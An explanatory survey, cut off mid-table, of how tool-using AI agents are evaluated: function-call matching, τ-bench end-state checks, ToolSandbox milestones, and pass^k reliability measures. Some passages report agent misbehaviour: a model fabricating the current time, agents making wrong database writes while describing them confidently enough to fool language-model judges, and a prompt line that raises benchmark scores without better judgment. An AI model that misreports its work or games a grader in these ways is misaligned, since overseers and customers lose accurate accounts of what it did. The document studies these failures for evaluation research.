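# How tool-using AI agents are evaluated in multi-turn conversations

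## What tests of tool use measured before 2024

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools and act over several steps to complete a task. Businesses use agents for customer service, for example, where the agent chats with a customer, looks up and changes records in the company's database, and must follow the company's rules. An agent's performance is harder to grade than an exam because the agent's questions and actions change what happens next. Some researchers approached this problem by testing whether a language model could write a correct function call. Others had already spent years testing dialogue systems, which talk with a user to get something done.

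A short refund conversation shows most of the parts. A customer writes to an online shop to ask for the price of a water bottle back. The agent asks for the order number, and the customer supplies it. The agent then sends the shop's software a structured request to run a function, `get_order_details`, with that number as its argument. Such a request is a tool call. The software returns the order: one bottle, delivered, paid by card. The agent names the sum that would go back to the card and asks whether to go ahead. The customer agrees, and the agent calls `return_delivered_order_items`. (The shop is imaginary, but both functions are among the retail tools that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, gave their agents.)

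The first of those calls is a read action, which only looks something up, and the second is a write action, which changes the database. An unnecessary read wastes a little time, but a wrong write can send money to the wrong place. The shop's written rules are its policy, which might let the agent take back only delivered goods and require the customer's explicit consent before any write. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the rule by which an agent picks its actions.) A turn is one message from the user plus everything the agent does before its next reply, so the refund took three turns. An episode is the whole run, from the first message to the end of the conversation.

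### Grading a single call

Tests in 2023 left out nearly all of this. For *Gorilla*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,645 functions that load machine-learning models from three public libraries, had GPT-4 write ten requests for each, and asked language models to answer a request with the right call. Running the code would not have shown whether an answer was right, because a call to the wrong model can work and produce similar results. More than 40 of the available models could classify an image, for instance.

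"Gorilla: Large Language Model Connected with Massive APIs" (2023) graded a model's API call by comparing it with a reference. A program parsed the call into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the function's name and arguments without the spacing and punctuation. In the paper's example, the model calls `torch.hub.load` with the repository `pytorch/vision`, the model `densenet121` and the setting `pretrained=True`. The call passes because the function, repository and model name all match; `pretrained` is optional, so the checker ignores it. A call that matched no function in the paper's API collection counted as a hallucination, and a call to a real but wrong function counted as an ordinary error. Without documentation, GPT-4 got 38.7% of the Torch Hub requests right and made up a function on another 36.6%. These results are now out of date, but the grading method is still used.

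The same group at Berkeley turned the method into a public ranking, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It was online by 13 March 2024, just after the period this section covers, when the software developer Willison (2024) linked to it in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard*. The first version had about 2,000 items. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese language models, describes three parts of the test: matching by syntax tree, running the generated call to check its result, and "relevance detection", where the model should detect that the offered functions do not suit the request.

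Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, reprint one Berkeley item in full. The user wants the sales tax on $30.45 spent in Chicago, Illinois, $52.33 in Sacramento, California, and $11.23 in Portland, Oregon. The only function on offer is `calculate_sales_tax`, which takes an amount, a city and a state. Suppose the model's first call gives 30.45, "Chicago" and "IL". Grading then runs roughly like this:

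1. The grader (the program that decides whether an answer passes) parses the output. Prose instead of a call fails here.
2. It compares the function's name with the reference.
3. It checks that every required argument is present and has the right type. These first checks are the ones that *APIGen* (2024), a paper on generating training data for tool calls, lists for the early leaderboard.
4. It compares each value with the answer key, meaning the answers that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct. Berkeley's key holds a list of acceptable values for each argument, so "IL" passes if somebody thought to list it beside "Illinois".
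5. It does the same for the other two calls. The order should not matter, since no call depends on another, but a single bad call sinks the item. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes this as an all-or-nothing rule.

Step 4 is the least reliable. Agarwal and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.3-chat answers with Berkeley's checker and with a more lenient one of their own. On Berkeley's single-turn items, the scores were close, at 84.1% and 86.7%. On Glaive, a different collection of function-calling examples, they were 44.0% and 88.5%. The answers Berkeley's checker rejected included a correct list of search keywords in a different order and a call that omitted a page number whose documented default was the expected value. The lenient checker may have accepted some wrong answers, but that is unlikely to explain a 44.5-point gap. Matching seems to work tolerably when the same people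 wrote the answer key and the checker, but poorly when the checker is used on someone else's dataset.

### Two benchmarks called ToolBench

Other groups avoided matching. Two of them published separate benchmarks called ToolBench within a few months of each other in 2023, and later papers cite both, which causes some confusion.

Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, assembled eight tasks involving tools such as a weather service, Google Sheets and a robot. If the instruction is to move the robot to position (20, 30), the expected call is `robot.move_to(20, 30)`; `robot.raise_arm(20)` uses the wrong function, and `robot.move_to(30, 20)` has the wrong arguments. Although there were reference calls, for most tasks the grader ran the model's calls and checked the outcome, so different calls that produced the same result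 also passed.

The other ToolBench, introduced in *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023), used 16,464 live web services from the marketplace RapidAPI. *ToolLLM* describes writing down one correct solution per request as infeasible, because the services kept changing and many routes could lead to an answer. ChatGPT graded the attempts instead. It agreed with human annotators 87.1% of the time on whether an attempt had completed the request, and 80.3% of the time on which of two attempts was better.

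Scores that depended on thousands of live services run by other people could not be compared reliably across years. *StableToolBench* (2024) reports that only 44.4% of the services still worked by early 2024. In its rerun of one of the original systems on one group of requests, the success rate was 34.0%, compared with 57.0% in the original paper.

These graders differ a great deal, but the tests share a limit that Yao and colleagues pointed out. The user sends only one message, which contains everything the agent needs. The agent may have to make several calls in a row, but it never has to get information from a person along the way. In the refund case, the customer's message would give the order number, the item, the card and permission to proceed, and the agent would have no shop policy to consult.

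### Recorded conversations and rule-based users

Dialogue researchers had been working on the conversational half for much longer, mostly with two kinds of test.

Some tests used recorded text conversations between people. MultiWOZ, a dataset from 2018, is a large collection of conversations about everyday tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a hotel, in which one person played the customer and another played the system. To test a dialogue system, a researcher gives it a conversation up to some point and compares its next move with what the person playing the system did. This takes few resources, and every system gets exactly the same input.

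The other kind used a program in place of the customer. In Jost Schatzmann's agenda-based simulator, from 2007, the program holds a goal (a refund for the bottle, to the card) and an agenda, which is a stack of things the user still has to say. When the system asks for the order number, a rule puts the answer on top of the stack, and the program takes it off and sends it. The simulated customer reacts to what the system does, so the same customer can have different conversations with two systems. But everything the customer can understand or say has to fit a category defined in advance. If an agent asks whether the lid was already cracked when the parcel came, it gets no sensible reply unless there is a rule about damage. This was fine for systems that spoke in the same fixed categories, but an agent built on a language model can ask questions that fall outside them.

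### Why a recorded transcript does not fit an interactive agent

Recordings have a worse problem, which a three-turn refund conversation can illustrate. In the first turn, the customer asks for a refund on a water bottle, and the shop's clerk asks for the order number. In the second, the customer writes "It's 4471", and the clerk looks up the order and asks whether to refund the money to the card or to a gift card. In the third, the customer writes "The card, please", and the clerk issues the refund.

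An agent in the clerk's place might start by asking for the customer's email address, which is just as good a question if the shop's software can find customers by email. The next recorded message is still "It's 4471". A capable agent may guess that this is an order number, look up the order, find two bottles of different sizes, and ask which one the customer wants to return. The next recorded message is "The card, please", so the agent cannot learn which bottle the customer meant. If it guesses, it may refund the wrong one. If it asks again, there are no recorded replies left, and it fails because it never made the refund call required by the test. It fails even though both of its questions were reasonable and the second was arguably better than the clerk's.

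A test can keep the conversation coherent by replacing the agent's reply with the clerk's after each turn. Agarwal and colleagues split recorded conversations in this way. They acknowledge that, in the Berkeley conversations in their collection, each turn starts from the reference history, so a mistake can neither carry over into a later turn nor be corrected there. The test therefore measures whether the agent would make the clerk's next move in the clerk's conversation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an agent as choosing each action based on everything it has seen and done so far, but in this test the clerk took the earlier actions.

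How much this matters probably varies by task. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations that involve no shop or database, compared models that wrote their own side of the history with the same models continuing a history written by GPT-5.5. Scores depended partly on which model wrote the history. A strong history from another model could raise them, for instance by keeping earlier constraints in view, while a weaker one helped little or even misled the model.

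The patch also doesn't help when an agent asks a question where the recorded clerk asked none. Agarwal and colleagues found this problem in ConFETTI, a set of 109 conversations that people wrote for testing tool calls. Customers say things like "the 25th of December", and the answer key lists 2023-12-25. Nothing in the conversation gives the year, so a model that sensibly asked for it would fail. Agarwal and colleagues had to add missing dates to 85 of the 506 test entries before they could use the set.

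### What the Berkeley leaderboard measures now

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has since moved well beyond single calls. According to its test package, version 2 added functions contributed by companies and open-source developers, version 3 added multi-turn conversations, and version 4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to format. By Ding's reading of the source code, web search and memory make up 40% of the version 4 score, multi-turn conversations 30%, and three single-turn parts 10% each, while format sensitivity does not count towards the total. These weights fit what the leaderboard's makers had found by then, that the best models already excelled at single-turn calls (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*).

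The multi-turn part has 800 items across eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. For their paper *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) read the checker's code in the March 2026 release. After each turn, the checker runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another, then compares the final states of the two copies. It also requires the model's results to include every result returned by the reference calls. This is a real improvement on matching calls against a reference, because the model may use different calls.

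The user's messages are still scripted, however, and come in the same order whatever the model says. If the model asks a question and waits for the answer, it makes no call in that turn, so it fails whenever the reference includes one. In the basic category, 322 of the 734 reference turns include an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting something, sending a message or spending money, without first checking with the user. An agent that followed the refund shop's rule about consent would fail all of those turns.

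Two of the benchmark's four multi-turn categories withhold something the model needs at one point, such as the name of the stock to buy. By the benchmark's own definition, the model should then ask for it, but the checker skips that turn. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) measured how this affects the ranking. They paired 223 such turns with otherwise identical ones where nothing was missing, and scored whether a model attempted the state-changing call when it had what it needed and held back when it did not. A model that always acts or always asks would score 50%. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 scored highest of seven models, at 80.7%, but ranked sixth by official score on the same items. When Liu and Han added one line to its prompt telling it to act and not to ask, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, with no detectable change in how well it decided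 when to act.

Kovalenko and Redchych took the opposite approach and let the scripted user respond. Their user can only approve a proposed action, or refuse it and repeat the original request. Models that tended to ask questions gained up to four points, and the rest gained nothing. Most of the gain came from clarifying questions, which this user can answer only by repeating the request. Giving a fuller answer requires a user that can understand unanticipated questions, so τ-bench has a language model play the customer.

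## τ-bench and the check of the final database

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench (tau stands for "tool-agent-user") in June 2024. A language model plays the customer, so there is no reference transcript to grade against. Yao and colleagues therefore leave most of the conversation ungraded and compare the shop's database after the episode with the state it should be in. This is called an end-state check.

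### The parts of a task

τ-bench has two imaginary businesses, a shop and an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products in various versions and 1,000 orders. The airline's holds 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 American cities and 2,000 reservations. The agent can't open these records directly. It has to go through tools, which are ordinary Python functions: 15 for the shop, of which 7 write to the database, and 13 for the airline, of which 6 do. The same call on the same records always gives the same result, so any difference between two runs of a task comes from the language models.

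The agent's standing instructions contain the policy. The software enforces some of the policy's rules. For example, it returns an error if the agent tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. The agent has to apply other rules without such a check. The airline's free baggage allowance varies with the passenger's membership level and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. Yao and colleagues compare this freedom to that of human staff or deployed agents in real companies.

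GPT-4 plays the customer, following a private instruction that describes the customer's identity, goals and preferences. It sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls or their results, and the agent sees neither the private instruction nor the answer key. The episode ends when the simulated customer sends the word STOP between hash marks. The agent can take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. Formally, each task is a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent observes only part of the full state at a time, which includes the database and the user, and the reward comes at the end.

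There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each one pairs a private instruction with the write actions that a correct agent would make and, for some tasks, facts that the agent has to tell the customer. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where both factors are either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the answer key's writes produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact, as an exact string of characters. Because the factors are multiplied, an agent that gets either one wrong scores 0.

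### Mei Davis and the water bottle

The paper prints one retail task in full. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Her instruction is to mention both requests together. If the shop will do only one, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. She is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

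The shop's policy allows either one return or one exchange per delivered order. A return changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", which rules out a later exchange. The answer key therefore has one write action, a call to `return_delivered_order_items` with the order number, the bottle's item number and Mei's credit card. It also has two required figures, 54.04 and 41.64. The first is the bottle's price in dollars. The second must be what Mei would save through the exchange, although the paper doesn't say so.

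An episode that passes could go like this:

1. Mei makes both requests. The agent asks who she is, and she gives her name and postcode. The agent looks up her account and the order.
2. The agent looks up the available versions of the bed and the chair, picks the cheapest of each and works out that the exchange would save $41.64.
3. It tells Mei that it can do only one of the two, and that the return would give her back $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
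4. Mei chooses the return. The agent reads back the details, and she confirms.
5. The agent calls the return function, and Mei's next message is the stop signal.

The final database matches the expected one and both figures appear in the agent's messages, so the reward is 1. The reward would still be 1 if the agent had looked up the chair before the bed, read the order three times, or expressed sympathy about the debt.

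Suppose a hastier agent returns the bottle as soon as Mei makes her requests, then tries to make the exchange. The order's new status doesn't allow an exchange, so the agent apologises and the conversation ends. The final database is correct because the return was the better choice. But the agent never worked out the $41.64, so $r_{\text{output}}$ is 0 and the episode fails. This seems right, because Mei got the better deal by luck and the agent never offered her the choice. If the agent had started with the exchange, the database would have been wrong too.

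The check on figures is crude because it ignores what a number refers to and would fail an agent that rounded the refund to "$54". An agent can also receive full reward for making the right return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, which breaks the policy, as Yao and colleagues point out. They describe a reward of 1 as possibly necessary but not sufficient for a good episode.

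### Why each task allows only one outcome

Mei's wish to save as much as possible is there largely for the grader's sake. Without it, the return and the exchange would both be reasonable, and an agent that handled the conversation perfectly would fail whenever the simulated Mei happened to pick the exchange. The same goes for details that hardly matter to anyone. If an instruction doesn't settle how the customer wants to pay, the simulated user may choose a credit card in one run and a gift card in the next, and the two runs leave different databases. (Mei's instruction doesn't name a payment method, so presumably her account offers only one sensible choice.)

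In a later set of banking tasks, a small difference in the final database can make an agent fail. One of the tools records a reason along with the action. According to *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training agents with tasks of this kind, no document tells the agent what reason to give and the answer key gives none, so an agent that enters any reason ends up with a different database and fails. *SENTINEL* changes the tool to save the default reason whatever the agent enters. The agent also copies the time of an identity check from a tool as text. *SENTINEL* changes the grader to interpret this text as a time before comparing it, so two ways of writing the same moment count as equal.

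Yao and colleagues tried to remove such ambiguities by hand. They first designed the databases, tools and policies, keeping them as simple as realism allowed. GPT-4 then wrote code that generated the customers, orders and flights, and the researchers fixed its bugs. Writing the tasks was slower. For each one, a researcher drafted an instruction, had an agent based on gpt-4-turbo attempt the task, read the transcript for places where the simulated user could have acted differently, and made the wording more precise. They repeated this until they saw no ambiguity left. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected every one that the agent never or rarely solved, since a very low success rate can mean that a task is either hard or flawed.

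This also made the answer keys easier to write, because a researcher could copy the agent's actions from a good run and correct them. The paper acknowledges that the tasks may be biased towards the way one model, gpt-4-turbo, handles conversations, because the researchers tuned the instructions while watching it. Inspecting the tasks with low success rates will probably catch an instruction that makes success impossible, but not a wrong answer key that gpt-4-turbo's actions happened to match. The process did miss some faults, as Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* now lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

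### Advantages and costs of grading the database

This work gave Yao and colleagues a grader that is fast, gives the same verdict every time and is unaffected by wording. Their main argument in Sierra's announcement was that no human or language model needs to judge the episode if the grader checks the database instead of the conversation.

There is some evidence that a language model reading the transcript can be a much worse judge than a check of the database. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and compared the benchmark's own scoring with the verdicts of a language model that read the transcripts. The model repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of episodes, which doesn't by itself show which was wrong. In 11 episodes, however, the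 agent wrote to the database when it should not have. The model passed at least 10 of these, whether or not it was given the policy, and a stronger model passed 6. A simple program that compared whether a write should have happened with whether one did caught all 11. The sample is small, but 10 misses out of 11 are hard to attribute to chance. Agents often describe a wrong action politely and confidently, which probably misleads a judge that relies mostly on their account.

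Besides requiring labour, the database check excludes a lot of ordinary customer service. Suppose a passenger would be happy with any flight on Friday morning. If three flights qualify, the task writer has to add a preference, such as the cheapest, and perhaps another to break a tie. The resulting customers know exactly what they want, including what they would settle for. Real customers often don't, and helping them decide is part of the job. τ-bench can test whether an agent finds the one right flight under a set of constraints, but not whether it makes a sensible suggestion when several would be fine.

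Nevertheless, the method is still in use. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business workflows, such as retail returns and travel requests at a consulting firm. The main check in every workflow compares the final records with a prepared correct state. This comparison also catches harmful extra changes, such as a duplicate support ticket. Additional checks cover things the database doesn't record, such as whether the agent revealed a hotel's confidential classification. An episode passes only if every check passes, so the score is a product of zeros and ones, as in τ-bench, but with more factors.

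### The results of 2024

Yao and colleagues tested 12 models, with at least three trials per task. OpenAI's gpt-4o did best, succeeding in 61.2% of retail trials and 35.2% of airline trials. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did about as well on airline tasks (34.7%) but much worse on retail tasks (44.2%), and the older gpt-3.5-turbo succeeded in 20.0% of retail trials and 10.8% of airline trials. These figures are averages over single trials (pass^1), and gpt-4o did much worse when it had to solve the same task in all of eight trials.

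τ-bench has only 50 airline tasks, so small differences between models' scores on them mean little. In other experiments in the same paper, gpt-4o scored 33.2% and 36.7% on these tasks, a gap larger than its lead over Claude 3 Opus.

These models are long out of date. By the end of 2024, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 46.0% on the airline tasks, according to results that Yao and colleagues published with their code. In November 2026, the best score on the revised airline tasks of τ²-bench was 80.0% in a ranking by OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to models at many providers. OpenRouter mainly uses the test to compare providers that host the same model, because it considers the models themselves good enough at the test now.

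The failures are more interesting than the scores. The researchers took one gpt-4o run of each of the 115 retail tasks and read all 40 that had failed. In 4 of them the fault lay with the task, because the customer's instruction had a typo or was ambiguous, and the researchers then fixed it. So a tenth of what the grader had counted as the agent's failures were really the benchmark's. The remaining 36 were the agent's fault, and Yao and colleagues sorted them by type:

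- In 20 episodes the agent either called the right kind of tool with a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. One customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter and not a battery or USB power. Exactly one lamp in the shop's inventory fitted, and the agent picked another. The simulated customer accepted it without checking.
- In 9 episodes it made the wrong decision, usually because it had missed a rule. The shop's exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent has to collect all the items before calling it. One agent exchanged a single item straight away, which left the customer unable to exchange the other.
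- In 7 episodes it did only part of the job. A customer asked for a wrong address to be corrected in all of their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

Avoiding the mistakes in the first group takes no special knowledge of the shop's rules, and these mistakes make up more than half of the total. The paper also found that gpt-4o lost only 4.4 points in retail when the researchers removed the policy, which fits this pattern. In 2024, then, the retail tasks largely tested careful searching and arithmetic. Tasks that required more writes were also harder, as one would expect when a single omission fails the whole episode.

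For the conference version of the paper, Yao and colleagues also checked whether the simulated user was causing failures. They tried four ways of producing its messages: a plain prompt, a prompt that had the model reason before each reply, and two versions in which a second model call checked the draft. For each, they read 50 failed airline episodes. The simulated user had caused between 2% and 4% of the failures, and the agent between 88% and 98%. The agent's share now looks too high, given the number of airline tasks with known faults. The reviewers presumably judged the agents against answer keys they had written themselves and believed to be right.

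A retail episode cost about $0.38 for gpt-4o as the agent and $0.23 for GPT-4 as the customer, so one pass through the 115 tasks would cost roughly $70. The paper gives a total of about $200, which would better fit three passes. Input accounted for 95.9% of the agent's cost, mostly because the policy and tool descriptions are long. Grading costs almost nothing, but the total depends heavily on the agent. On Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Retail*, a 2025 leaderboard, a run with Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $46 and scored 72.2%, while one with a preview of GPT-4.5 cost $1,135 and scored 70.4%.

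### ToolSandbox and credit for intermediate steps

The reward was 0 for all 40 failures, so sorting them meant reading all 40 transcripts. In the lamp episode, the agent did nearly everything right but got the same score it would have got if it had never found the customer's account. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on building better agent benchmarks, also lists efficiency and interaction quality among the things that a single check of the end state misses.

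Two months after τ-bench, a group at Apple published *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that grades the agent's intermediate steps. It has 1,032 scenarios for an assistant with 34 tools, most of them for things a phone can do, such as sending messages, setting reminders and looking up contacts. Like τ-bench, it has a simulated user, but it has no company policy. The difficulty comes from the state of the phone. For instance, sending a message requires cellular service, which can't be switched on in low battery mode. The user typically doesn't mention this, so the agent has to work it out from error messages.

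Each scenario has milestones, which are events that must happen. Suppose that a user wants to text a friend and cellular service is off. There are four milestones:

1. The phone's settings show cellular service as on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments. This can happen before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the function for sending a message with the right arguments, after both of the above.
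4. The message database contains a message to exactly the right number, with roughly the right text.

For every milestone and every turn of the episode, the grader calculates a similarity between 0 and 1. It then looks for the way of assigning turns to milestones that gives the highest average while respecting the required order. With $m$ milestones, the score is

$$\text{score}_{M+} = \max_f \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}\big(v_i, f(v_i)\big)$$

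where $v_i$ is a milestone and $f(v_i)$ is the turn assigned to it. An agent that turned on cellular service, found the friend's number and then ran out of turns would get (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Some parts of a milestone can be matched loosely, such as the text of the message, which the grader compares by word overlap. Others have to be exact. The grader combines the parts by a geometric mean (it multiplies them and takes a root), so a wrong phone number brings the fourth milestone down to 0 however good the text is.

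There are also minefields, which are events that must not happen. If one occurs, the whole episode scores 0. Lu and colleagues use them mainly for impossible requests. In one scenario, the user asks a question that depends on the current time, but the agent has no tool for finding it. The agent should say that it can't help, but GPT-4 made up a time and called the function that calculates the difference between two dates, so it scored 0.

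As Yao and colleagues describe the τ-bench grader, an agent can read any data in any order, recover from a failed call, and take any route that leads to the right database. Lu and colleagues nonetheless criticise τ-bench for requiring the agent to match one predetermined sequence of actions, with no room for correcting errors. The criticism is partly right about writes, since an order that the agent has wrongly exchanged can't be exchanged back. But it applies at least as well to milestones. In the texting example, an agent that found the friend's number in an old message and never searched the contacts would finish the task and still lose a quarter of the score.

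gpt-4o came first in ToolSandbox as well, with an average of 73.0. This isn't comparable with its 61.2% in τ-bench's shop, because it is an average degree of similarity and not a share of tasks completed. The breakdown by category tells us more than the average. On scenarios where success depended on the phone's settings, GPT-4 scored 69.2 and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 82.6. GPT-4 had a habit of issuing several calls at once, even when one depended on another, such as switching on cellular service and sending the message at the same time. The test environment makes such calls collide every time. On the impossible requests, gpt-4o got only 42.0, whereas a small model from Mistral got 76.8. Lu and colleagues dismiss the second result as a side effect, since the Mistral model often failed to call any tools at all and so rarely hit a minefield. On scenarios that needed several tool calls it scored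 9.5.

Milestones can also show how far a failed run got. In one example from the paper, gpt-4o ran out of turns before finishing. An end-state check would record only the failure. The milestones show that the agent had dealt with the phone's settings and asked for the current location, but had used most of its turns on the settings. A developer who sees this knows that the agent can recover from errors but needs to do so more efficiently.

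ToolSandbox takes more work to build than τ-bench. One specialist wrote the scenarios, another played the agent to check that each could be completed, and the team then ran at least four rounds of tests with real models. Lu and colleagues say that writing the intermediate milestones takes deep knowledge of the tools and many revisions, which makes the benchmark hard to enlarge. They also put more effort into the simulated user than τ-bench's developers did. When its prompt contained only a goal, the simulated user made something up in 12.4% of episodes and failed to follow its instructions in 6.2%. Telling it what the user does and doesn't know, and showing it an example conversation, reduced these rates to 7.0% and 0.8%.

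### When partial credit misleads

Partial credit can also reward a harmful action. Most schemes would give about half marks to the agent that exchanged one of two items in τ-bench's shop. But the first exchange locks the order, so the other item can't be exchanged at all, and the customer is worse off than if the agent had done nothing. For customer service, the all-or-nothing reward is probably closer to how the customer would judge the result.

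Most later work that gives partial credit therefore keeps the strict pass-or-fail result and adds to it. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, gives each task a set of linked checks and reports the share that passed next to the success rate. If a check fails, every check that depends on it also counts as failed, so an agent can't get credit for steps that build on a mistake. *SENTINEL* uses partial credit for training, where an agent that fails every attempt would otherwise learn nothing from them. A success earns 1 before any penalties, while a failed episode earns at most 0.3, in proportion to how many of the answer key's actions the agent performed, so the half-finished exchange would earn some credit but much less than half.

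Partial credit is also harder to give consistently. Two agents can make the same progress by different routes, and a grader may give one more credit. *PartHackBench* (2026) tests for this by holding real progress fixed and measuring whether the grader's credit changes. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) has a model judge the agent's work against a list of requirements, each tied to a quotation from the task, and lets the model abstain when the record of the episode doesn't contain enough evidence.

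A more cautious option is to leave the score unchanged and locate failures separately. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) does this for conversations in which several participants hold different tools and information. Success still depends mainly on the final database. A program searches the log of messages, proposed calls and disclosed facts for the point where an episode failed, without using a language model to interpret them. This gives less detail than hand-written milestones, but an agent can't raise its score by completing only part of the task.

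## Repeated trials and the measurement of reliability

An agent that succeeds in 60% of trials might handle the same 60% of tasks every time, or it might handle each task on some attempts and not on others. A shop could use the first agent and send the requests it can't handle to human staff, but with the second, the shop wouldn't know which requests to send. The averages in the last section would be the same for both agents, so Yao and colleagues also ran each task several times and measured how often all of a task's trials succeeded.

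### pass^k and pass@k

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") measures reliability as the chance that all k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. The name is adapted from pass@k, an older measure from tests of code generation, which is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate programs and needs only one that works. A customer usually has one conversation, so an agent that serves customers needs to succeed consistently.

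If an agent solves a task with probability θ, then pass^k for that task is θ^k. Nobody knows θ, so it has to come from the data. Suppose there are n trials of each task and c of them succeed. The obvious estimate, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. Yao and colleagues use these instead:

$$\mathrm{pass}^{\wedge}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

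Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The first fraction is the share of all groups of k trials that contain only successes. Because the trials are independent, each group has probability θ^k of containing only successes, so the expected value of this share is also θ^k. The second fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures.

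Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight trials of a task, and k is 4. There are 70 ways to pick four trials, and 15 of these groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. (Raising the success rate of 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32.) Only two trials failed, so every group of four includes at least one success, and pass@4 is 1. The same eight trials therefore give a score of 21% if the agent has to succeed in all four trials, or 100% if it has to succeed in at least one.

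In τ-bench, the simulated customer words its messages differently in each trial, so pass^k partly measures whether the agent can handle different wordings of the same request.

### Equal averages, unequal reliability

An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never the rest has a pass^8 of 0.60. One that solves every task with probability 0.6 has a pass^8 of 0.6^8, or about 0.017, but its pass@8 is higher, at 0.999 compared with 0.60. For a given average success rate, pass^k lies between the average to the power of k and the average itself, and these two agents are at the limits of that range.

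In 2024, gpt-4o succeeded in 61.2% of single retail trials, but its pass^8 was below 25%. That is well above the 2% it would have scored if all tasks had been equally uncertain, but well below the 61% it would have scored if it had either always solved or always failed each task. Many of its successes were therefore on tasks that it sometimes failed. An agent would produce similar figures if it always solved just under a quarter of the tasks and solved each of the others about half the time.

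### Few trials and few tasks

Scores like these have two sources of random error. The agent might have been lucky in the trials, or the benchmark might happen to contain tasks that suit it. Suppose an agent attempts 50 tasks once each and succeeds in 80%. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.80 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.80 \pm 0.11$$

or roughly 69% to 91%. Many of the differences that people read off leaderboards are smaller than that.

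Running every task more often helps only with luck in the trials. *One Success Isn't Reliability* separates the two parts. With T tasks and n trials of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{n}\right)$$

where τ² is how much the probability of success varies between tasks. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If the agent in the example solves every task with probability 0.8, then τ² is zero, and 20 trials per task narrow the interval from ±11 points to about ±2.5. If it always solves the same 40 tasks and never the other 10, the interval stays at ±11 points however many trials there are, because every repetition gives the same answer. Real agents are somewhere in between.

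Treating all trials as independent can therefore make a result look much more precise than it is. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, GPT-5.4 made 10,140 attempts, 20 on each of 507 tasks, and succeeded in 65.4%. Treating these as 10,140 separate tasks would give an interval of about 64.5% to 66.3%. The paper's interval, which accounts for the repeated tasks, is 62.2% to 68.5%, more than three times as wide.

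Even this interval assumes that the tasks are a random sample of some larger set, but people wrote or selected them. The interval is therefore a rough guide to how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. Comparing two agents task by task often gives a more precise answer about which is better on these particular tasks.

### ThinkingBox

The 507 tasks belong to ThinkingBox, which Microsoft released in August 2026 for running this kind of repeated test. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. The simulated guest doesn't mention the booking reference or the wish to be away from lifts and ice machines unless the agent asks. A careless agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but leaves the request field empty. To pass, the agent has to record the request in the booking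 and close the support ticket with the correct resolution. A language model checks the agent's reply only for whether it told the guest that a quiet room depends on availability.

Grading the records matters because most failed trials look successful. *One Success Isn't Reliability* examined 79,853 failed trials by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent made at least one write call and ended the conversation normally, with a final message and no open question.

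Repeated trials must also be independent, which requires that none of them leaves changes behind for the next. If one agent adds the quiet-room request to a shared database, the request will already be there when the next trial starts. ThinkingBox starts new copies of the tool servers for every trial, loads the same initial records, and shuts the servers down afterwards, even if the run crashes. Many trials can therefore run at once without affecting each other's data. When a conversation ends, the grader collects the final records through functions that the agent can't see.

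These are the results for five of the 18 models in the paper, with 20 trials per task:

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 trials | Tasks passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
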